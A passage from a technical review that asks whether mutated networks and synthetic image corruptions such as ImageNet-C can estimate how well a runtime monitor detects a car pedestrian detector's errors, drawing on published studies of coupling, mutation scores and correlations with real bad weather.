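All these percentages are shares of faults, and a fault counts as matched even if only one mutant in hundreds matches it. The share of mutants that match a fault is far smaller. It was below 4 percent for every operator that Laurent and colleagues used, and between 2 and 3 percent in the tool comparison by Ojdanic and colleagues. It was 9.9 percent in the stricter study by Gay and Salahirad, who placed mutants only on the repaired lines. A mutation score gives every mutant equal weight, so it depends mostly on mutants with no demonstrated connection to a known fault.

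### What the mutation score predicts

Even if coupling holds, tests may detect different shares of mutants and real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared the two shares in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* Their main example was Space, a program of about 6,000 lines developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585, and ran each set on the faulty versions and on a tenth of the program's 11,379 mutants.

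The median set detected 75 percent of the mutants and 76 percent of the real faults. This is the closest the software evidence comes to showing that a detection rate carries over from mutants to real faults, but the agreement is between averages. Individual sets detected between 65 and 82 percent of the mutants and between 53 and 97 percent of the real faults, though four fifths of the sets detected between 71 and 82 percent of the real faults. Some of the spread is due to chance, because there were only 38 real faults.

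Just and colleagues describe a later replication on the same program, Space, in which Namin and Kakarla used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the mutation score and the detection of real faults.

Andrews and colleagues also studied seven smaller programs into which ten people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The tests detected a smaller share of these faults than of mutants, by an average of 6 to 34 percentage points depending on the program. How the original researchers selected the faults helps to explain the gap. They had discarded about 38 percent of the proposed faults because at least 350 tests detected them, and another 18 percent because they were too hard to detect.

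How hard planted faults are to detect therefore depends on how researchers choose them. Hand-picked faults made the tests for the seven small programs look worse than they were, while many of the injected faults in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* were too easy to detect.

The mix of mutants also depends on the method that generates them. In the study by Gay and Salahirad, a single operator, which replaces the value that a function returns, produced 58 percent of the mutants. This share reflects how many replacements the operator could insert, not how often programmers make that mistake. Records of past mistakes could provide better proportions. *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* mentions a list of 296 mistakes that the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported in his typesetting program TeX. A tester can use such a list to estimate how often programmers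 write one code element instead of another, and choose mutations with the same probabilities. In the bias formula, this would correct the shares of the types but not any difference in detection rates within a type.

Mutation scores are more useful for comparing sets of tests. In a second experiment, Just and colleagues generated 35,141 sets of tests with automatic tools. For each fault, they compared the sets that detected it with those that did not, counting only mutants in code that both sets ran. The sets that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults the researchers could analyse. The average probability that a detecting set scored higher than a non-detecting one ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across the five programs; 0.5 would mean no relationship.

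The size of a test set complicates such comparisons, because larger sets tend to detect more mutants and more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, compared sets of the same size and found only weak correlations between mutation score and real fault detection. The sets with the highest mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. A tester can thus improve a test set by raising its mutation score, but cannot infer from the score what share of real faults the set detects. Just and colleagues did not interpret the absolute scores, which equivalent mutants may have lowered.

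During code review, Google's mutation system shows developers a few mutants that survived the existing tests, rather than a score, and the developers decide whether to write tests for them. Petrović and colleagues found that as reviewers and developers saw more mutants in a file, new mutants in that file became less likely to survive. In this use, a mutant only has to suggest a worthwhile test, so the proportions of different kinds of mutants matter much less.

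### Carrying the assumption over to a monitor

A developer who relies on coupling to evaluate a monitor treats the monitor as a set of tests, synthetic failures as mutants and natural failures as real faults. The analogy is weakest in how tests and monitors recognize errors. A software test normally contains the correct answer, so it fails whenever a fault makes the program give a different one, however complex the fault is. This helps to explain why tests for simple faults also catch complex ones.

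A monitor in a moving car has no correct answer to check the network's output against, so it relies on indirect signs of error, which can depend on the cause. A network may report low confidence when it misses a pedestrian in a noisy image, but be fully confident when it misses a person in a wheelchair because its training images contained too few wheelchairs. Coupling between software faults therefore gives little reason to expect that a monitor that detects the first failure will detect the second.

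The competent programmer hypothesis also has no clear equivalent for a trained network. Its formal version states that a correct program exists close to the one under test. Nobody can write down the correct function for recognizing every pedestrian, and nobody knows whether a slight change to the network's weights would remove its dangerous errors. A developer can estimate coverage without proving the network correct, but only if small changes to the network or its input produce the kinds of failure that occur in service. Of the software faults studied, mutants imitated wrong algorithms least well. A network that has learned to recognize pedestrians by the wrong features may be more like a program with the wrong algorithm than one with a mistyped comparison sign.

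Even if coupling held for monitors, it would apply only to a monitor that detects all or nearly all simple failures. Software testers can meet this condition by adding tests until they detect every non-equivalent mutant. Each new test adds some running time but doesn't make the existing tests less effective. A monitor is a single detector whose alarm threshold is fixed once the car is on the road. Its developer could lower the threshold until the monitor flagged every synthetic failure, but it would then also stop the car unnecessarily more often. Training the monitor on the failures it missed could raise its score on similar synthetic failures without improving its detection of natural ones.

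A usable monitor will therefore usually miss some synthetic failures, and the coupling effect does not determine how many natural failures such a monitor detects. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of the 100 synthetic failures in a test set. Suppose also that ten natural failures are perfectly coupled to the synthetic ones, meaning that each natural failure has a corresponding group of synthetic failures, and any monitor that flags the whole group also flags the natural failure. If five of these groups fall entirely within the 90 flagged failures and the other five each include at least one missed failure, coupling guarantees the detection of only five natural failures. The monitor could detect 90 percent of the synthetic failures and 50 percent of the natural ones without violating the coupling effect.

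The agreement that Andrews and colleagues found in Space does not close this gap, because it is an average over thousands of random test sets. The car has one monitor, and its developers may have designed or tuned it with particular synthetic failures in mind.

Mutation testing and diagnostic coverage also count different things. One failing test is enough to kill a mutant, but a monitor has to detect each dangerous failure when it happens. If a mutated network overlooks 200 pedestrians in a set of images and the monitor flags ten of these errors, a tester who counts mutants would record one kill out of one, even though the monitor detected only 5 percent of the failures. A developer who uses mutated networks to estimate coverage therefore has to count individual failures rather than mutants.

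Researchers could test for coupling in monitors directly by adapting the paired comparison of Just and colleagues. They would need two versions of a monitor with the same false alarm rate, one of which detects a natural failure that the other misses. If the better version also detected synthetic failures that the other missed, and this happened for most natural failures, developers would have some justification for using synthetic failures to choose between monitors, though not for quoting a coverage figure.

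## Mutating the network or its training

To test a monitor by mutation, a developer makes an altered copy of the pedestrian detector, runs both networks on labelled street images and gives the monitor the images that only the copy gets wrong. Post-training mutation changes the weights or structure of the finished network. Pre-training mutation changes the training data or the training program and trains a new network. This takes far longer but can reproduce mistakes that developers make.

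### Altering a finished network

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function, which determines the neuron's output. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced eight operators that change these parts directly.

| Operator | Change to the network |
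|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Adds random noise to selected weights |
| Weight shuffling | Rearranges the weights of a neuron's incoming connections |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero |
| Neuron activation inverse | Reverses the sign of a neuron's sum before the activation function |
| Neuron switch | Exchanges two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer deactivation | Removes the effect of a whole layer |
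| Layer addition | Inserts a new layer or a copy of an existing one |
| Activation function removal | Removes the activation function of a whole layer |

In their experiments, the weight and neuron operators altered 1 percent of the weights or neurons. The operators that add or deactivate a layer work only where the layer's input and output have the same shape, because otherwise the network would not run. In the same year, Shen and colleagues published MuNN, a tool with five similar operators. DeepMutation++, the successor to DeepMutation, added nine operators for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech.

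The operators differ greatly in strength. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) used each operator to make 20 mutants of one network that recognizes handwritten digits. With Gaussian fuzzing, some of the 20 mutants were right and others wrong on 0.28 percent of the training images. With neuron activation inverse, the share was 99.97 percent, and two mutants of the same network differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points.

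Kim and colleagues suspected that existing operators change too much at once. Even Gaussian fuzzing can reverse a weight's sign. In DeepMutation++, it multiplies the weight by one plus a random number, so the sign reverses when that number is below −1. Their tool, MuFF, multiplies selected weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so the sign never reverses. With λ = 0.25, for example, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6.

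Post-training mutation is fast because it needs no new training. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) reports that mutation analysis of a small digit-recognition network took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, compared with more than 123 hours with a tool that retrains. However, these mutations, such as shrinking a twentieth of a network's weights, are not mistakes that developers make. The closest fault that occurs in practice is a memory fault in the chip. Ma and colleagues state that they designed their mutation operators to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults.

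Altering the weights also causes a problem for monitors that read the network's internal activity. Kim and colleagues compared networks by the distribution of their neurons' outputs and found that MuFF's mutants resembled one another more than they resembled mutants made by retraining. A monitor trained on the original network's normal activity may respond to the alteration itself, flagging the mutant's correct outputs along with its errors, so the developer also has to measure false alarms on the mutant.

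### Altering the data or program and retraining

Ma and colleagues also proposed eight operators that apply before training. Five change the training data by duplicating, mislabeling, deleting or reordering examples, or by adding noise to them. The other three change the training program by removing a layer, adding a layer or removing activation functions. The data operators can affect the whole training set or a single kind of example, so a developer could delete only the images of cyclists.

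DeepCrime, a tool by Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, bases its mutation operators on recorded mistakes. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2026), by Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, describes the underlying taxonomy of 92 types of fault. The taxonomy's makers analysed 1,059 entries from StackOverflow and GitHub and interviewed 20 developers. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), which uses DeepCrime to generate test images, DeepCrime's makers added issues from two other studies, proposed 35 operators and implemented 24.

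DeepCrime can, for example, mislabel part of the training data, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or replace the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). To imitate a data shortage, it could delete 30 percent of the training images for the car's pedestrian detector and retrain it with everything else unchanged.

DeepCrime trains the original model and every mutant 20 times by default. Kim and colleagues needed an average of 5.7 hours to produce one mutant with DeepCrime across four tasks, including digit recognition and steering a simulated car. MuFF took 5.7 minutes and DeepMutation++ took 23 seconds. Even a few dozen pre-training mutants may be impractical for a large pedestrian detector that takes days to train.

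### When a mutant counts as killed

An ordinary program usually gives the same output every time, so one differing test result is enough to kill a mutant. Neural network training normally starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two networks trained with the same code and data will make some different errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, removing certain layers left the digit network's predictions unchanged. When they applied this operator to 20 separately trained copies, the results still disagreed on 0.99 percent of the training images, only because training is random.

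Jahangirova and Tonella therefore proposed a statistical definition of killing in 2020. A tester trains the original and the mutant several times each and measures the accuracy of every copy on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the two groups of accuracies meet both of these conditions:

p-value < α and effect size ≥ β

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. The effect size measures the difference relative to the spread within each group. The effect-size condition is necessary because, with enough training runs, even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the original's accuracy varies between 96.5 and 97.5 percent across training runs. A mutant that averages 96.9 percent would probably survive, while one that averages 94 percent would not.

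DeepCrime calculates a separate mutation score for each operator, based on how strong a change must be before the test set detects it. In an example by Kim and colleagues, the training set kills every mutant with noise in at least 30 percent of the training data, but the test set kills only those with noise in at least 50 percent. The score is (1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

The usual mutation score counts a mutant as killed if it gets any test image wrong, and a large test set almost always contains at least one such image. DeepMutation therefore counts the classes in which a test set kills each mutant. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant gets the first two wrong and another gets all four wrong. The usual score is 1, because the images kill both mutants. DeepMutation's score is 5/20, or 0.25, because they kill the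 first mutant in two of the ten classes and the second in three.

None of these scores measures a monitor's detection rate. A drop in accuracy doesn't show which errors the mutation caused, so the developer has to compare the trained copies on each image.

### Discarding trivial and unkillable mutants

A trivial mutant fails so often that almost any test detects it, and an unkillable one behaves like the original. Ma and colleagues discarded mutants that misclassified more than 20 percent of the test images that the original classified correctly. By default, DeepMutation++ also discards mutants with less than 90 percent of the original's accuracy.

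DeepCrime and MuFF use the training set to find unkillable mutants. The original network normally performs best on these images, so slight damage shows up most clearly there. If the training set does not kill a mutant, the tools exclude it from the score.

MuFF then searches for the weakest change that the training set still detects. For example, if the mutant at λ = 0.5 dies, MuFF tries 0.25, and if that one survives, it tries 0.375, and so on until the range is very small. At each step it alters 20 trained copies of the network, then creates as many as 80 more mutants if the average accuracy is still too uncertain. If the average has not settled after 100 mutants, MuFF rejects the setting as unstable.

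Kim and colleagues judge the surviving mutants by their sensitivity to the quality of the tests:

sensitivity = (score on strong tests − score on weak tests) / score on strong tests

For classification tasks, the weak tests contain only images that the original network classifies with high confidence. Sensitivity averaged 77 percent for MuFF, 52 percent for DeepCrime and 17 percent for DeepMutation++ across the four tasks.

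High sensitivity helps developers find gaps in a test set but may make mutants less useful for testing monitors. A sensitive mutant fails mainly on images about which the original network was already unsure. If the mutant is also unsure about them, a monitor that uses the network's confidence score will catch many of these errors. The test set will then contain few confident mistakes, which are the hardest for such a monitor to catch. Kim and colleagues did not test monitors, so the size of this effect is unknown. The filters partly determine how difficult the failures are, much as the choice of hand-planted faults did in the software experiments.

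### How closely mutants match developers' mistakes

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared both kinds of mutant with real faults. It selected 86 faults from four public collections, and each fault had a faulty and a corrected version. Nineteen were problems in the training data, such as duplicates and missing values. The other 67 were mistakes in the training program, such as an unsuitable activation function. All concerned classification, and none crashed the program.

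The researchers trained each model five times. DeepCrime generated a median of 153 pre-training mutants per fault. DeepMutation++ generated post-training mutants, first with its default settings and then with increasingly aggressive ones, up to altering every weight or neuron.

For each test input, they calculated a killing probability, which is the share of trained copies that get the input wrong although the matching copy of the corrected network gets it right. If three of five copies do so, the probability is 0.6. Let m be an input's killing probability for the mutant and f its killing probability for the real fault. Two measures, summed over all test inputs, compare them:

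coupling strength = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

Coupling strength is the proportion of the mutant's failures that the real fault also causes. Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the proportion of all failures caused by either the mutant or the real fault that both cause. The following example has four test inputs.

| Input | Mutant (m) | Real fault (f) | Smaller value | Larger value |
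|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, and overlap is 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.4. Coupling strength ignores the fourth input, on which only the real fault causes an error. If the test set contained six more inputs like it, coupling strength would remain 0.6, but overlap would fall to 1.2 / 9.0, or 0.13. Overlap is more useful for testing a monitor because it counts the failures that only the real fault causes, and a developer who relies on the mutant never finds out whether the monitor detects them.

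Pre-training mutants resembled the real faults more closely on both measures:

| Result | Pre-training mutants | Post-training mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Median coupling strength, by operator | Above 0.50 for most, about 0.60 for the best | About 0.50 for the best |
| Median overlap, by operator | About 0.15 to 0.25 | Below 0.20 |
| Faults for which this kind had the higher median coupling strength | 56 | 30 |
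| Faults for which this kind had the higher median overlap | 64 | 22 |

The last two rows slightly favour pre-training mutants because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for those mutants. Pre-training mutants also had a significant advantage over both sets of post-training mutants in statistical tests on the medians. The operators with the strongest coupling removed the validation data (examples held back to check progress during training), changed the batch size (the number of examples processed before each adjustment), or removed a layer's bias term. Among post-training operators, those that altered weights or neurons did better than those that altered whole layers.

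A coupling strength of 0.5 can arise by chance. Suppose a real fault makes the network fail on half of all inputs, and a mutant fails on a random tenth of all inputs. About half of the mutant's failures will also occur in the faulty network, so coupling strength would be about 0.5 even though the two are unrelated. Overlap would be 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09. Ahmed and colleagues compared the kinds of mutant with one another rather than with a chance level, so their results are better evidence for the ranking than for the realism of either kind.

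The accuracy filter may explain part of the gap between the two kinds. The post-training mutants had to keep at least 90 percent of the original's accuracy, which limited how many errors they could cause. If a real fault makes the network fail on half of the inputs and a mutant makes it fail on a tenth, their overlap cannot exceed 0.2, even if the real fault causes every failure that the mutant does.

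Mutants were less realistic for faults in the training data than for faults in the program. For the 19 data faults, overlap stayed below 0.4 with every kind of mutant. In some other cases, the task was too easy to reveal any difference. One fault came with only 20 training examples, and every pre-training mutant reached 100 percent accuracy, while the faulty network reached only about 60 percent.

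### How real the benchmark faults are

These results also depend on whether the faults in the public benchmarks really happened. Jahangirova and colleagues examined five such benchmarks with 490 faults, 305 of which were suitable for analysis. They compared each fault with the forum post or code change it came from and checked four conditions.

| Condition | Faults that met it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 52.8% |
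| The correction matches the source | 72.8% |
| The training data match the source | 71.8% |
| The training data are realistic | 42.6% |
| All four | 15.4% (47 faults) |

One forum post described a digit-recognition network that was 10 percent accurate because its developer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images. Correcting the mistake raised accuracy to 95 percent. The benchmark's correction also changed two activation functions and the batch size, which nobody in the discussion had suggested. In another case, the benchmark's makers lacked the original chemical data, so they arranged the output values quoted in the post into eight columns and used them as the training set.

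About 84 percent of the faults came from StackOverflow, where posts often omit part of the code or the data. Benchmark makers have to supply the missing parts, and Jahangirova and colleagues consider this not very different from mutating programs by hand.

They then tried to reproduce 90 faults: those that met all four conditions, plus others from a benchmark of mismatched array sizes, for which they waived the two conditions on training data. They reproduced 49, of which 46 behaved consistently over 20 runs. However, 29 of the 49 came from the array-size benchmark. These faults stop the program with an error message, so they never produce a wrong prediction that a monitor could catch.

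Jahangirova and colleagues also compared the faults with DeepCrime's operators and found that the tool could imitate 62 of the 305 faults (20 percent), and 16 of the 90 they tried to reproduce. Reaching even these figures requires applying DeepCrime repeatedly, because it makes only one change at a time and 38 percent of the faults combined several.

Ahmed and colleagues took 67 of their 86 faults from three of these five benchmarks. Jahangirova and colleagues found that 42 of the 142 suitable faults in these three met all four conditions, and they could reproduce 20 of them. Ahmed and colleagues required their faults to run and to change the network's behaviour, but did not check them against the original sources. The benchmark makers may therefore have partly invented some of these "real" faults, in which case the experiment compared automatic mutants with handmade ones. The other 19 faults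 come from a collection that Jahangirova and colleagues excluded because it lacked matching faulty and corrected data. Ahmed and colleagues created the corrected versions with whichever cleaning method gave the best-performing network.

### Developers' mistakes and hard inputs

Even if mutations imitated developers' mistakes perfectly, we might learn little from them about how well a monitor works. Jahangirova and colleagues define a deep learning fault as inadequate behaviour caused by human error during development or training. A network that is 10 percent accurate because of mislabelled data will not be deployed in a car. The network that is deployed has passed its tests, and it fails on difficult inputs, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van at dusk. Ahmed and colleagues also accept, citing Panichella and Liem's *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*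 (2021), that the hypotheses behind software mutation testing do not transfer directly to deep learning.

The definition of killing widens the gap. An input kills a mutant only if the original network gets it right, so the failures a developer collects from mutants all occur on images that the deployed network handles correctly. This excludes every natural failure in the same set of images.

One reply is that some mutations reproduce the causes of natural failures. Suppose a developer removes all images of wheelchairs from the training set, retrains the network and tests it on the removed images. Any resulting errors come from a gap in the training data, and such gaps also cause natural failures on unfamiliar objects. If the monitor learns from the same data, the developer must retrain it without those images too. This method can only imitate gaps for which the developer already has images,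 and it doesn't measure how often such gaps cause failures in service.

A stronger reply is that mutants may predict natural failures without resembling them. In TEASMA, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested this idea with a network's own errors instead of developers' mistakes. They ran a trained network on its training images and grouped the ones it got wrong by visual features, treating each group as one underlying fault. A set of images detects a fault if it contains at least one image from the fault's group. The number of groups ranged from 191 to 3,118 across eight combinations of network and image collection.

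The researchers next drew many samples of different sizes from the training images. For each sample, they calculated the class-based mutation score, using post-training mutants, and the share of faults detected. They fitted a curve to these pairs and used it to predict the share of faults that samples of test images would detect. The predictions followed the actual results closely, with R² of at least 0.94 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). The typical error, averaged over the eight combinations, was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

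The relationship between mutation score and fault detection differed greatly between networks. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to detecting 20 percent of the faults in a network that reads house numbers, but 80 percent in one that classifies clothing. The score became useful only after the researchers calibrated it on each network's natural errors.

As in the software experiments, sample size probably explains much of the correlation, because larger samples tend to include images from more groups. A measure of image variety that does not involve the network correlated almost perfectly with fault detection on the training images. The correlation was below 0.1 when the researchers instead averaged the share of mutants that each image exposed, a score that does not grow with sample size. Mutants did add some information, since the typical prediction error on test images was 0.18 with the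 variety measure, twice as high as with the mutation score.

TEASMA predicts how many kinds of a network's errors a set of images includes, whereas diagnostic coverage concerns whether a monitor would recognize those errors without labels. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also assume that the training and test images have similar distributions, so their results do not cover a car that encounters new weather or unfamiliar objects.

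The equivalent experiment for monitors would compare each monitor's detection rate on mutants' failures with its rate on the original network's natural errors, across many monitors and networks. If the two rates were stably related, developers could correct the rate measured on mutants. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues have to fit a new curve whenever the network changes, and a correction for monitors would probably also need refitting, with a new set of natural errors each time.

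## Corrupting the input image

Corrupting images avoids the long training that pre-training mutants need. A developer adds noise or artificial fog to labelled street photographs and collects the images on which the deployed pedestrian detector now fails. The labels stay valid, so one set of photographs can produce thousands of failures within hours.

### The common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became a standard set of corrupted images for testing models. It applies 15 alterations to ImageNet photographs at five severities each, so every photograph has 75 altered copies.

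| Group | Alterations | Conditions they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured glass, a camera that moves quickly or approaches the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
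| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Unusual lighting, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose alterations they considered common in natural images, but gave no figures for how often each occurs. Many of the alterations include a random element; for example, each photograph gets its own fog pattern.

### How the noise and fog are computed

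The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. It first scales each colour value in the image to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). For Gaussian noise, it then adds a random number to every value x:

x′ = clip(x + σz)

Here z is a new random number each time, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant σ sets the strength of the noise, and "clip" changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. For photographs of ordinary size, σ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5. At severity 1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 typically changes by about 0.08. At severity 5, about 19 percent of such values become 0 or 1.

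For fog, the program generates a cloud pattern F with values between 0 and 1. It starts from a coarse grid of points and repeatedly fills the gaps, giving each new point the average of its neighbours plus a random offset. The offsets shrink as the grid becomes finer. The program then mixes the pattern into the photograph:

x′ = (x + cF) × m / (m + c)

In this formula, m is the largest value in the original photograph and c sets the density of the fog. Suppose m is 1 and F is 0.5 at a pedestrian's dark coat (x = 0.1) and at the pale wall behind it (x = 0.9). At severity 1, where c is 1.5, the coat becomes 0.34 and the wall 0.66, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.32. At severity 5, where c is 3, it shrinks to 0.2.

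The formula does not include the distance to objects in the scene. Real fog hides a distant pedestrian more than a near one, but the artificial fog may be densest over someone five metres away and leave a person at 80 metres almost clear.

### Severity as a convention

The severity numbers have no physical unit, such as visibility in metres, so an engineer cannot look up how often a car will encounter fog of severity 3. The steps between them are also unequal. Fog severities 3 and 4 both have a density of 2.5 and differ only in how rough the cloud pattern is. The amount of corruption at a given severity also depends on image size. In yamle, σ for the strongest Gaussian noise is 0.38 on ordinary photographs but only 0.10 on images up to 32 pixels wide, which is weaker than severity 2 on ordinary photographs.

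Severities are also hard to compare between alterations. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six new corruptions, including one that imitates dust and droplets by covering 2 to 30 percent of the image. It adjusted their strengths using two standard measures of the difference between a clean and an altered image, but at severity 5 the new corruptions were still often harsher than those from the original suite.

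*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object. That makes sense for testing a classifier, which can't be expected to recognize a hidden object. But a car's monitor still has to raise an alarm when dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian, although an image that bad may also be easy to flag.

The choice of severities can change a monitor's detection rate considerably, as these invented figures show:

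| Severity | Network's errors | Errors the monitor flags | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 3 | 140 | 105 | 75% |
| 4 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 5 | 420 | 399 | 95% |

The monitor flags 85 percent of all 1,000 errors, but only 65 percent of those at severities 1 to 3. Strong corruptions cause the most errors and, in this example, are also the easiest to detect. The 85 percent figure therefore overstates the share of errors the monitor would catch in a car that mostly encounters light fog and slight blur.

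### Combining the scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize a network's results in two steps. For each corruption, they add up the network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

Corruption Error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

If a network gets 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the foggy images wrong at the five severity levels, and AlexNet gets 40, 45, 50, 65 and 75 percent wrong, the network's Corruption Error for fog is 165 / 275, or 60 percent. The mean Corruption Error is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents difficult corruptions from dominating that average.

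The classifier ResNet-50 had a mean Corruption Error of 76.7 percent, meaning that its error rate on corrupted images averaged 76.7 percent of AlexNet's. But it was also more accurate on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error rate on clean images before comparing them, ResNet-50 scored 105 percent, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

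"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" formally defines corruption robustness by weighting each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world, but its mean Corruption Error weights all 15 corruptions equally. Three of the 15 are types of noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the score however often a camera produces noisy images. Equal weighting sets the shares qᵢ in the bias formula without using the natural shares pᵢ, which the designers did not know.

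*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes how a benchmark can count much the same weakness more than once. This happens when it includes several overlapping corruptions, meaning that networks that cope well with one also tend to cope well with the others. The resulting estimate of robustness varies considerably with the choice of corruptions.

### Comparison with real bad weather

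In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial corruptions with real weather in images of street scenes. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, which contains 5,000 labelled images recorded in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and image-processing backbone for Cityscapes.

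The researchers applied the 15 common corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They then tested the same networks on ACDC, a collection of real images of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Their main score was mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region of a class divided by the number in either, averaged over the classes.

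The table gives the correlations between the networks' scores on artificial and real images. The last column, calculated from these correlations, shows how much uncertainty would remain if a developer used a straight line to predict a network's score on real images from its score on artificial ones. At 100 percent, the prediction would be no better than guessing the average score of all the networks.

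| Artificial images | Real images | Correlation | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 65% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 50% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 73% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 94% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 96% |

The 0.759 correlation is between average scores, not an average of the correlations for separate conditions. A network's worst score on any corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. Two other accuracy measures gave similar results, with correlations between 0.688 and 0.858.

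Artificial snow did well even though it looks different from real snow to a person. As with mutants, a realistic appearance was a poor guide to similar behaviour. The result for brightness may be weak because yamle's version of this corruption only makes images lighter, while night makes them darker. The missing distances may explain the result for fog. Frost, which overlays a photograph of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, but a developer would have had little reason to choose it in advance. The suite does not include a rain corruption.

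The correlations for single conditions are also imprecise. If the 26 networks were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many of the networks share a design or a backbone, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones in relative comparisons, although individual corruptions can fail as proxies. The same group reaches a similar conclusion from the segmentation results in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark. The benchmark also includes 61 object detectors, which are closer to the car's pedestrian detector, but it tests them only on synthetic corruptions.

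### What the correlation leaves open

Even if networks' error rates on artificial images correlate perfectly with their error rates on real ones, a developer who knows only the artificial results cannot work out any one network's real error rate. Suppose three networks miss 10, 20 and 30 percent of pedestrians in artificial fog. The correlation is 1 whether they miss 30, 40 and 50 percent in real fog or 12, 14 and 16 percent.

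A developer who had tested enough networks on real images could fit a line and predict a new network's real score from its score on corrupted images. The prediction would be limited, as the last column of the table shows. Even with the average of all 15 corruptions, about two thirds of the original uncertainty remains.

The result is even weaker evidence about a monitor's detection rate, since Agnihotri and colleagues did not test any monitors. Suppose the pedestrian detector has the same error rate in artificial and real fog, missing 100 people in each of two equally large sets of images. A simple monitor raises an alarm when the contrast of the whole image falls too low. Artificial fog reduces contrast everywhere, so the monitor flags 90 of the 100 errors in that set. Real fog may hide a distant pedestrian but leave the nearby road and cars sharp, so the monitor might flag only 40 of the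 100 errors in real fog.

The segmentation score also does not measure danger. A person far down the road covers few pixels, so missing that person barely changes the score.

### The dispute over natural images

Some of the correlation may arise only because better networks do better on every kind of image. Agnihotri and colleagues compared scores without adjusting for accuracy on clear images. An earlier study of 204 ImageNet classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), did make this adjustment.

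Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on a new set of images minus the accuracy expected from its result on the standard test set. If ordinary networks with 80 percent accuracy on the standard images usually reach 70 percent on the new ones, a network that scores 80 percent on the standard images and 73 percent on the new ones has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

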